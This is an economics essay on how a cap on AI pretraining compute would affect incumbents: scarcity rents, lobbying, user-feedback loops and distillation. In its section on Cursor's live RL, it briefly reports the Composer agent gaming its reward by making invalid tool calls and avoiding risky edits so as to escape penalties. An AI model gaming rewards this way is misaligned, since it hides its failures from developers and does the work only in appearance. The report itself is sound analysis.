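Under Pachocki's plan, the limit would move once developers reached the agreed safety milestone. Entrants that had improved their methods in the meantime might then overtake the grandfathered model in a single run. Because the incumbent would lose its exclusive position, it would have a commercial reason to argue that the milestone had not been reached. It would probably have considerable influence over the decision, as one of the few companies able to judge such a claim. The industry could avoid this by setting the first limit at or below the error of the best existing model, so that no company started out past it.

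## What are existing model weights worth when nobody may train their equal?

The owner of a grandfathered base model has an asset that entrants can't lawfully reproduce at any price until better methods let them match it. The extra income this brings is a scarcity rent. Its size depends on how long entrants must wait, whether several companies own similar models, what their suppliers charge and how easily customers can switch.

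### How a cap removes the ceiling on price

When anyone may pretrain, a set of weights is worth little more than the cost of training an equal set. Suppose a base model would cost $500 million to match. A company in a hurry might pay the owner $600 million for a copy, but if the owner asked for $5 billion, the company would do better to train its own. The most a buyer would pay also falls each year as chips and training methods improve.

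A cap that stops the company from training an equal model removes this ceiling. The company would then pay at most the difference between what it could earn with the incumbent's weights and what it could earn with the best alternative base model. If those figures are $6 billion and $4 billion a year, the incumbent's weights are worth up to $2 billion a year to the company. A strong base model with openly published weights would shrink this difference for everyone who owns a closed one.

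Economists have studied similar effects in pollution control. In 1975, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why firms may prefer a limit on quantity to a tax. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) summarises their reasoning for an industry of identical, competing firms. If the government limits each firm's pollution, and firms can comply only by producing less, total output falls and the price rises. Unless the limit is very severe, the new price exceeds average cost and every firm earns a rent.

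For example, suppose each firm made 100 units at an average cost of $10 and sold them for $10. Under the limit, it makes 80 units at an average cost of $11, and the price rises to $13, so it makes a profit of $160. A pollution tax could raise the price by as much, but the government would collect the difference between price and cost.

The AI equivalent of the tax would be a charge for permission to pretrain above a threshold. If the charge were $2 billion and training cost $500 million, an entrant could train its own model for $2.5 billion, so the incumbent's weights would be worth at most about that much to the entrant. An outright ban sets no such maximum, so an incumbent that cared only about the value of its weights would prefer the ban.

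Stavins points out that these rents last only while barriers keep new firms out. Those barriers usually stop existing firms from expanding too, so the firms with no plans to grow gain the most. A pretraining cap would likewise favour the company with the strongest base model over rivals with enough money to overtake it. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's lead in June could prove fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Under a cap, Google could still spend that money on chips and RL, but not on a larger base model.

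### Old power plants and taxi licences

American air-pollution law shows how owners behave when a rule exempts what they already own. Since the 1970s, the New Source Review programme has required new power plants to meet strict emission limits. Existing plants are exempt unless their owners make a major modification that increases emissions. Legislators apparently expected old plants to retire and cleaner ones to replace them.

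Instead, owners kept the old plants running. Stavins reviews a study of 1969 to 1983 which found that environmental regulation had raised the age of power plants by more than 22%. Some utilities ran old plants at full capacity while cutting output from newer ones, because the newer plants had to run expensive equipment to remove sulphur dioxide. In the organic chemicals industry, the exemption kept some plants open that would otherwise have been unprofitable.

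A pretraining cap would probably keep old base models in service for longer too. Weights don't wear out, although the information in them goes out of date. Owners would also have a reason to stretch the definition of permitted work. In 1999, American regulators accused several electricity companies of passing off major upgrades as routine maintenance. A similar dispute could arise over whether "continued pretraining" is a new training run or maintenance of an old model.

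Taxi licences give a better idea of what such an exemption is worth, because owners can sell them. In New York, only a car with a licence called a medallion may pick up passengers who hail it on the street. The city froze the number of medallions in 1937. There were 11,787 by the early 1940s, and that number didn't change until the 1990s, despite rapid growth in the city's population and economy. Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* reports that medallions for company-owned taxis sold for a median of $1.2 million in 2013. The price should equal the present value of the profits buyers expect from the medallion.

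Then Uber and Lyft drew passengers away. By the end of 2016, the median price of a company medallion in New York had fallen to about $625,000, and prices in Chicago were down roughly 80%. A New York medallion sold for $241,000 in March 2017, according to CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* (2017).

The city had kept its limit on medallions, but passengers could order a car by phone instead of hailing one, and the medallion's legal protection didn't cover that. Medallion prices also kept rising for at least two years after Uber arrived in New York in May 2011, so a protected asset's high price is poor evidence that its protection will last. An incumbent AI company would face the equivalent danger if competitors could lawfully build an equally good product without an equal base model.

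Uber was one of several influences on medallion prices. Bagchi found that prices were lower when more people searched Google for Uber, but couldn't isolate Uber's effect from those of interest rates and new licences for taxis outside central Manhattan. Fintech Nexus, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes banks and brokers pushing loans that thousands of buyers couldn't afford as the price climbed from $200,000 to over $1 million. Some of the peak price therefore reflected easy credit, and some of the collapse would probably have happened without new competitors.

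### What a temporary rent is worth

The taxi limit had no end date, but under a compute cap the rent shrinks as better methods let entrants catch up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a base model earns its owner a rent of $10 billion a year when the cap takes effect, and that this shrinks evenly to zero over 18 months. The owner receives $7.5 billion in total. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the value today is slightly lower:

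V = R × [1/r − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (r²T)]

R is the starting annual rent, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years until the rent reaches zero. With R = $10 billion, r = 0.10 and T = 1.5, the weights' scarcity value is about $7.1 billion. If the rent stayed constant forever, it would be worth R ÷ r, or $100 billion.

The table applies the same formula to several of the waits calculated earlier for an entrant that starts with a fivefold compute gap.

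| Yearly improvement in pretraining methods | Time until the rent reaches zero | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 11 months | $4.4 billion |
| 3 times | 18 months | $7.1 billion |
| 1.57 times | 43 months | $16 billion |
| 1.17 times | 10 years | $37 billion |
| No effect on the rent | never | $100 billion |

The last row could apply to a perplexity limit that never moved, if an incumbent's model were already past it. Only politics or substitutes could then end the owner's rent. If there were a 20% chance of that each year, the rent would be worth roughly $10 billion ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or $33 billion. The kind of limit regulators choose could therefore matter more to an incumbent than the size of its technical lead.

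A rent of $10 billion a year would not be out of proportion to the industry's current income. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's share prospectus, thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that pace, the rent would be about 15% of the company's revenue.

### Who would end up with the money?

Unlike taxi medallions, weights can be copied, which could eliminate most of the rent. Each medallion permits one car, so limiting medallions holds down the total supply of taxi rides even if thousands of owners compete. An AI company can copy its weights onto as many chips as it can get, so the cap would limit how many companies owned a strong model, but not how many customers each could serve.

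Suppose a task costs $1 to run and customers would pay up to $5 for a strong model to do it. A single owner could charge close to $5. Two owners with equal models and plenty of spare chips would have reason to undercut each other until the price was close to $1, and customers would keep about $4. The owners would then earn almost no scarcity rent, even though no entrant could build an equal model.

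In practice, the owners may not have the spare chips. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A company that can't serve more customers gains little by cutting its price. Part of its profit would then come from the chip shortage, and that part would shrink as more chips arrived, even if the weights stayed just as scarce.

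Anthropic's accounts show that margins can be high without any cap. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which left about 85 cents of each dollar. Tom's Hardware estimates that 66 cents remained after partner fees and marketing. Anthropic had these margins even though its closest rival offered a comparable model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) judged the race between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call in the second quarter. Competition between two strong incumbents therefore doesn't automatically push the price down to the cost of running the model.

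Most of that margin pays for research on the next model, though, so it is not a rent. The company still made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A cap could turn some of this spending into profit by ending the race to pretrain larger models. But if the incumbents then competed by spending more on RL, most of the money would go to chip and cloud suppliers.

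Those suppliers already take a large share. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, which also develops the rival Grok models, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. The agreements run into 2029. Long contracts might stop a supplier from raising its prices in time to capture much of an 18-month rent, but they would matter less if the rent lasted longer.

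Some suppliers would also benefit as shareholders. Grogan (2026) notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic while selling it cloud services and chips, and that Amazon's stake had a reported value of $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon would receive part of any rent Anthropic earned, even if Amazon never raised its own prices.

Grogan doubts that pretraining gives a company a lasting advantage. His evidence includes openly available models that approach the frontier, DeepSeek-R1's reported training cost of under $6 million, and GPT-5's use of less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If the best permitted base model can support a product as good as the incumbent's, the rent will be close to zero. But his examples come from a market where everyone was free to pretrain. Under a cap, open models already published would still limit the rent, but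 their developers might be unable to train stronger ones.

Customers can also limit the rent incumbents earn by switching between them. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. thezvi attributes this slow growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, though some people blame the season. However, The Indian Express reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much with Anthropic as a year earlier. This is better evidence of rapid market growth than of loyalty, since the same customers may also have increased their spending with OpenAI.

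The rent is therefore likely to be largest if the cap takes effect when one company is well ahead, as OpenAI might be if no rival has a base model close to its 0.76. If several companies have similar base models, competition should pass much of the rent on to customers.

A large rent could help its owner widen the technical lead by paying for more RL, inference and engineers. But the leading companies may already have more money than they can usefully spend. According to thezvi, Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Another $7 billion would help such a company much less than getting chips earlier.

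### Buying, stealing and lobbying

Under a cap on pretraining compute, a wealthy company that wants a base model as strong as an incumbent's may have to buy an AI company, because it could no longer build an equal model itself. Even second-rank incumbents could become attractive targets. Second Thoughts counted five companies that had been able to spend billions of dollars on frontier models, and considered three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) unsuccessful in the main race. If those three had base models that exceeded the cap, each would own a model that no new company could train.

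Incumbents would also have a reason to buy each other. Suppose two competing incumbents each earn rents of $2 billion a year, while a single owner of both models would earn $10 billion. If the rents shrink to zero over 18 months, a merger would raise the models' combined value from about $2.9 billion to $7.1 billion. Competition authorities would have to take such a merger more seriously than they would today, since no new company could enter and bring prices back down.

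Licensing model weights is riskier for the owner than selling a taxi medallion, because the owner keeps the original and the buyer of a copy becomes a competitor. Under a cap, Microsoft might charge its planned licensees far more for MAI-2 Base, or forbid them to compete with its own products.

A cap would also make stealing weights more tempting. Without a cap, theft saves the thief the cost of training an equal model, perhaps $500 million, but under a cap it provides a model that the thief couldn't lawfully train at any price. The temptation would grow most for organisations bound by the cap that could use a stolen model secretly, for example in their own research. A foreign developer outside the cap could still train an equal model, so its motive would change less, unless it was short of chips.

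The owner would also have more to lose. If someone published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run them, and the owner's rent might quickly disappear. This gives incumbents a stronger commercial reason to pay for security, so it isn't clear whether more thefts would succeed.

The owner of a valuable rent also has an interest in keeping the rule that creates it. In the example of the permanent limit, lobbying that cut the yearly chance of repeal from 20% to 10% would raise the value of the rent from $33 billion to $50 billion. Opposition would be weak, because companies that haven't yet formed can't lobby. Stavins cites a similar case from the 1960s, when California's car owners defeated a requirement to fit pollution controls to their existing cars, while future buyers of new cars had no comparable organisation.

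New owners of the weights would also want to keep the cap. According to Living Economics' *Yellow Cabs, Red Tape*, people who bought New York taxi medallions at the high market price earned only a normal return, because they had already paid the previous owner for the scarcity. Similarly, a company that bought weights at a price inflated by a cap would earn only a normal return while the cap lasted and would lose much of its investment if the cap ended.

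### Do calls to slow down serve incumbents?

Critics often accuse AI companies of asking for limits to keep competitors out. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some in Silicon Valley see Anthropic's chief executive as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI progress and shut out the competition. China's Global Times called Amodei's first essay on pacing an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

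Tech Trenches argues more specifically that a company that has just sold shares in an $81 billion offering can afford government testing, a resident evaluator and a compulsory wait, while a laboratory trying to reach the frontier must pay for the same things with a fraction of the money. It also lists several safety announcements made close to a product launch or fundraising event, but concedes that it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

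This argument is weaker than the one about scarcity. A fixed compliance cost makes entry more expensive, but an entrant that pays it is still allowed to build an equal model, which limits how much the incumbent's weights are worth. Amodei's proposals also centre on waiting periods and capability tests for finished models, which would restrict what incumbents can do with the models they have. A pretraining-only cap would protect incumbents much more than the rules he has asked for.

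The usual reply is that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, risking slower capability gains and lost revenue, as its prospectus describes. Amodei has also said that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The prospectus is weak evidence by itself, because companies disclose every risk they can think of. Anthropic's lists 88, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Holding back a finished model while rivals keep selling theirs is better evidence, although outsiders have only the company's estimate of what it lost.

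Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest and notes that he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. The private lobbying by Amodei's company, Anthropic, also doesn't quite fit the accusation that it wants regulation to keep entrants out. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Trenches treats this as hypocrisy because Amodei's public essay asks for much more. But a company that mainly wanted to keep entrants out would have had little use for such a narrow law.

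thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept independent evaluators by itself but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A company worried about both safety and its rivals would take this position, and so would one hoping for a scarcity rent. An incumbent's support for a common cap therefore reveals little about its motives. Support for a rule that also restricted its existing models would reveal more, because that rule would reduce the rent.

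The rent would be the same whatever the motive. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that governments may need to pace AI development, but want them to avoid any regulatory apparatus that people could easily misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Regulators could check a pretraining cap for that risk without settling what anyone intended. They could count the independent companies that own a base model above the limit on the day the cap takes effect, and compare how close those models are to one another.

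## Does having more users make an incumbent's model improve faster?

Customers bring an incumbent information as well as income. When someone accepts, corrects or abandons a model's work, the company serving the model can record what happened and train on it. A pretraining-only cap would leave this kind of training free, so the company with the most users might be able to pull ahead on feedback alone. The proposed loop has four steps:

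1. More people use the model, or the same people use it more.
2. The company collects more feedback on the model's work.
3. Post-training on that feedback improves the model.
4. The better model attracts more use, which produces more feedback.

Cursor has shown that the first three steps can work. There is much less evidence that the whole loop compounds. Economists have measured this best in web search, where the loop hardly compounds.

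### What companies can learn from use

| Record | How a company can train on it |
|---|---|
| Ratings, and choices between two answers | As pairs of better and worse answers, or to train a second model that scores answers during RL |
| Suggestions that users accept or reject | As a reward in RL |
| Edits to the model's work | As corrected examples for fine-tuning, or as a reward when the work survives unedited |
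| Agent tasks that succeed or fail | As a reward, with the successful attempts also serving as examples |
| Requests the model handles badly | As new practice problems, once someone has built a checker for them |

Feedback on particular answers goes out of date quickly. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that the RL method behind Cursor's autocomplete needs suggestions from the version of the model being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch how users react to it. Hard requests stay useful for longer because any later model can attempt them.

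A large archive of old reactions is therefore worth less than a steady supply of new ones. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) similarly uses Google's search monopoly to argue that market power increasingly comes from control over future data, and less from the data a company has already stored.

### When does the loop compound?

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms whose products improve as they serve customers. A product's value to a customer is:

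value = s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value without any learning from customers, N is the number of periods the firm has served the market, and f(N) is the value that learning has added. Each firm may sell at a loss for a while to get more data. In the basic model, the firm that wins the first period wins every later one, and its advantage grows until it has nothing more to learn.

An entrant that starts with less data can still be that winner. Suppose learning has already added $20 a year to the value of the incumbent's product, which is all it can add. The entrant starts at zero but would gain $5 a year for four years, so it would be behind by $20, then $15, $10 and $5, and then level. If both firms value next year's money at 90% of this year's, the incumbent's data advantage is:

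0.1 × (20 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.729 × 5) = $4.52 a year

The factor of 0.1 spreads the temporary shortfall over all future years. The entrant wins if its product, leaving aside what either firm has learned from customers, is at least $4.52 a year better. If the entrant learned faster at first, gaining $10, $5, $3 and then $2, its product would need to be only $3.45 a year better.

For an incumbent's lead to keep growing, the gain from extra data must not shrink too quickly, and users must respond to quality. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives smart thermostats as a case where the first condition fails. A thermostat soon learns when its owner likes the house warm, after which more data adds little. This helps explain why Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now has strong competitors.

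Suppose an incumbent has ten times as many users as an entrant and collects 10 units of feedback a month to the entrant's 1. The table gives the incumbent's lead in points under three assumptions about how feedback improves a model. In the second column, every unit adds 0.1 points. In the third, every tenfold increase in a company's total feedback adds 5 points. In the last, gains approach a ceiling of 20 points, and a company gets half of that from its first 20 units.

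| Months of collecting | Steady gains | Diminishing gains | Gains with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 2.9 |

With diminishing gains, each tenfold increase in data adds 5 points. The incumbent always has ten times as much data as the other company, so its lead stays at 5 points however long they both collect data.

That lead can still grow if it attracts users away from the entrant. Doubling the incumbent's data advantage, from 10 times to 20 times, would add 1.5 points. Let g be the number of further points that each extra point of lead eventually brings by attracting users. If g is below 1, the lead settles at:

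final lead = initial lead ÷ (1 − g)

If each extra point raises the incumbent's usage relative to the entrant's by 10%, g is about 0.21 and the lead ends up 26% larger than it started. If each point instead doubled relative usage, g would be 1.5 and the lead would keep growing until something else stopped it.

More data can keep adding a lot of value even when it improves accuracy only slightly. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy takes far more data than reaching 90% but may be worth much more. AI agents could be similar if customers will leave them unsupervised only once failures are very rare. A company with enough users to find those rare failures might then keep a valuable advantage long after its average scores level off.

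The calculations also assume that feedback from one customer improves the product for others. If an assistant remembers how one person likes reports written, only that person benefits. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. It makes existing customers less likely to leave, but doesn't help the company win new ones.

### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain explains its training with a simple reward, although the real one also considers factors such as the size of the suggestion. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

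0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns a reward of 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model learns to show the first and withhold the second. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion. Programmers benefit from fewer distractions, but the result is weak evidence that user feedback made the model much better at writing code.

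Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version for serious regressions and releases it. In a comparison run on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

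These results are more informative than Tab's, because an edit usually has to be somewhat useful to stay in the code. But the gains in quality are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles it took to achieve them. Neither post compares training on all the feedback with training on half of it, so we can't tell how quickly the returns to more feedback diminish.

A company also needs enough users to make live training practical. Jackson and colleagues report that the reward is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress. At 400 million requests a day, Tab receives about 33 million every two hours. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need about eight days to receive as many. The rival could keep the data usable by leaving the same version of its model in service for those eight days, but the model would improve far more slowly.

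Users' reactions are imperfect rewards, too. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems, but a company with more users would still have had to find them.

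The method is public, but an entrant lacks the traffic. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version for the code editor Continue. This version counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or waits ten seconds.

GitHub, which sells the rival programming assistant Copilot, also credits developer feedback for improvements to its models. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new custom model, but doesn't separate the effect of usage data from that of other changes.

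### Evidence from search engines

Search engines have used a similar loop for much longer. They record which results people click and use those clicks to rank results for the next person who enters the same query.

*How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) reports the cleanest experiment on whether more user data improves search results. The small search engine Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of past user data. Assessors rated the results without knowing which search engine they came from. For the more popular queries, quality began to level off at 20% of Cliqz's data. For the rarer queries, which made up 74% of traffic, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all of its data.

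*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft's much larger search engine, Bing. The researchers followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked on the top result as more searches came in. The gains were close to logarithmic, with each doubling of past searches adding roughly half a percentage point. They estimate that having all of Google's data would raise this click rate on Bing from 23.5% to 24.8%, but they consider this part of their work speculative because it depends on strong assumptions.

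The two results are compatible because, on a logarithmic curve, going from 1 search to 10 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Cliqz had seen most rare queries only a few times, so even a little more data would have helped, whereas Bing already had a lot. A shortage of user data is therefore a serious problem for a tiny entrant but a much smaller one for a company with many users.

A study of a single kind of data may understate the advantage of having several kinds. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) studied about 80 million Yahoo! searches from the summer of 2010. They found that more searches for a term improved its results faster when Yahoo! knew more about the people searching. An AI company with many long-standing customers might likewise learn more from each new customer reaction than an entrant would, because it could interpret the reaction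 using that customer's history.

The loop also requires users to notice better quality and act on it. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 people. They paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and for part of that group they secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. The estimated effect of the worse ranking was a 3.4 percentage point drop in Bing's share, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the true drop could have been as large as 9 points.

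Allcott and colleagues then simulated both halves of the loop together. Feedback amplified other changes in market share by only about 1%, which corresponds to a g of roughly 0.01. Giving Bing access to Google's data left Google's share at 88.9%.

Google's users protect its position mostly because they don't switch. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to switch to Bing, 33% chose to keep Bing afterwards, and many of them said it was better than they had expected. In the simulation, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. An AI incumbent could benefit from the same inertia even if it never trained on user data.

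Business customers for AI probably respond to quality more than people choosing a search engine do, since they pay for the work and can measure whether it succeeds. Anthropic's slower growth while its models were relatively weak may be an example. Many customers use several models, so they can quickly move work to a better one, which makes g larger. But they also keep sending some work to the weaker company, which gives it feedback and a chance to recover.

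So the figure of 0.01 is probably too low for AI. It would have to be about a hundred times too low for the loop to run away, and neither of Cursor's posts provides evidence of that.

### Substitutes for users

An entrant can train on problems it makes or buys. The large RL gains on maths described earlier came from problems with known answers and needed no customers. Even Cursor, which has a lot of live traffic, trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it, so real users are most valuable for teaching a model what people want when their instructions are vague.

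As agents take on longer tasks, users will check in less often. Jackson and colleagues expect fewer but clearer reactions, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. This could help a company with few users if it learns more from each completed task, or hurt it if it has too few completed tasks to learn from.

Entrants can also pay people to judge answers. Jain notes that most other developers rely on fixed datasets or paid labellers. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that data access doesn't currently keep firms out of generative AI, because developers can get training data from open sources or buy it. This argument is stronger for text than for feedback. An entrant can buy documents in bulk, but to get programmers' reactions to its own model's latest suggestions, it would have to hire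 testers, who may not behave like customers with work to finish.

Contracts prevent incumbents from training on much of the data they handle. In 2023, OpenAI stopped training on data that customers sent through its API unless they opted in. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it began training on the chats and coding sessions of individual users who didn't opt out, but the change didn't apply to business plans or the API. A company's most demanding requests may well come from businesses whose data it has promised not to train on. Its user count or revenue can therefore greatly overstate how much feedback it can use.

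Businesses can still use such data to improve their own versions of a model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses a market in which firms pay a model's owner to fine-tune it on their private data. If the contract keeps a bank's fine-tuned version separate, for example, other customers don't benefit from what the model learned from the bank's records. The owner earns money from the fine-tuning, and the bank may be more reluctant to leave, but the owner's general model doesn't improve.

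The best feedback may also belong to a company that builds on someone else's base model, such as Cursor. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor got a useful model to customers quickly and then specialised it around real use. When a programmer uses another company's model inside Cursor, the model's owner receives the requests, but Cursor is better placed to see whether the programmer kept the code. Model owners can respond by building their own applications, as Anthropic has with Claude Code and OpenAI has with Codex.

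Under a cap, Cursor would be an entrant that already had users, and their feedback could partly make up for a weaker base.

### What a pretraining cap would change

A cap would mainly make user feedback a larger share of the remaining progress. Suppose an incumbent's product improves by 30 points a year, with 15 from larger pretraining runs, 2 from user feedback and 13 from everything else. If a cap removed the 15 points from larger pretraining runs, feedback would account for 13% of progress instead of 7%, but it would still add only 2 points a year.

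A cap on pretraining compute might slightly strengthen the feedback loop between user data and model improvement. When a company moves to a new base model, it has to repeat much of its post-training, and some of what the old model learned from users may be lost. Under a cap, the company could keep improving the same weights for years. But the gains from additional user data would also shrink over time, and an entrant could then catch up with much less data.

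The more important effect is on entry. In the earlier example, an entrant could overcome the incumbent's data advantage if its product was worth $4.52 a year more to each customer in other respects. If the cap also left the entrant with a base model worth $10 a year less to each customer, its other advantages would have to be worth $14.52. Once better methods let it train an equally good base model, advantages worth $4.52 would be enough, or less if it had been learning from its own users in the meantime.

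## Can entrants copy a stronger model through its API?

An entrant barred from pretraining an equally strong base model might still copy much of what an incumbent's finished model can do by sending it questions through the API and training its own model on the answers, a form of distillation. Experiments show that this works well on the kinds of tasks the entrant's model is trained on. There is much less evidence that a model with a weaker base can match the incumbent's on other tasks. However, American developers accuse rivals of copying at a scale that no published experiment has tested.

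### What a student needs from its teacher

A student learns most from each token when its developer can see the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while the probabilities also show which other tokens would have fitted and how well. The student's training error on one token is:

error = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

The cross-entropy error is summed over every possible next token. If the teacher gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.94. Training pushes it towards the minimum of 0.90, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. A company can train this way on its own models or on published weights. Commercial APIs generally hide the probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) explain in *The False Promise of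 Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

A developer can also fine-tune the student on the teacher's output, which requires only text. Any paying customer can collect final answers, but many American developers hide the step-by-step reasoning behind them because it is more useful for training.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student then learns from the grades by RL. An entrant can get these grades through an API as easily as any other text. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains why the grader's ability matters. A weak model can check a simple sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language.

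In a more detailed version, the teacher gives a probability for every token of the student's attempt. Alibaba reported that for its Qwen3 models, this raised the score on a competition maths test to 74.4%, compared with 55.0% for training on the teacher's finished answers, and used about a tenth as much compute as RL. This usually requires the teacher's hidden probabilities, but Microsoft researchers have shown that a developer can do without them by training another model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's.

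Most leading developers forbid customers to copy their models through an API, according to Liu's CNN report *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). OpenAI sells distillation as a service, but for making custom versions of its own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation.

### How much can a weaker base learn?

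Gudibande and colleagues made early copies of ChatGPT by fine-tuning base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better.

However, the copies did no better than their own base models on tests with known answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Training on more ChatGPT text sometimes made them worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and the crowd workers often missed the copies' errors.

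Copying a single skill went much better. ChatGPT wrote about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one test of facts from Wikipedia, and a student trained on them improved greatly on that test, coming close to ChatGPT's accuracy. For general ability, moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding examples, which puts an entrant whose base is capped at a disadvantage.

These copies learned from ordinary chats, before reasoning models existed. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 72.6% on a competition maths test this way, compared with 47% after large-scale RL on the same base. According to CNAS, Epoch AI also found meaningful gains on particular tests in some distilled models.

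DeepSeek's result makes sense because RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces itself, and training on a teacher's solutions makes such answers more common. An entrant could therefore copy a stronger model first, then use its own RL to make progress on problems that were previously out of reach.

Microsoft AI doubts that such progress would continue for long, arguing that abilities learned by imitation lack the "steerability and robustness" that long RL runs need. It presents this as a design principle for a model trained without distillation, so it had reason to favour that view. A fair test would run the same RL on two models of equal starting ability, one distilled and one not, and see which levelled off first.

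The student's size also limits what it can absorb. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, using the method that matches probabilities. Their formula has this form:

student's error = teacher's error + M × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of weights in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. M depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text, so a big enough student with enough data approaches its teacher's performance.

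A stronger teacher can produce a worse student when the student is small. For example, a teacher with an error of 2.0 might produce a student with an error of 2.3, while a better teacher, with an error of 1.8, might be so much harder to imitate that the student ends up at 2.4. Busbridge and colleagues observed this pattern and call it the capacity gap. The best teacher for an entrant with a small base model may therefore not be the incumbent's best model.

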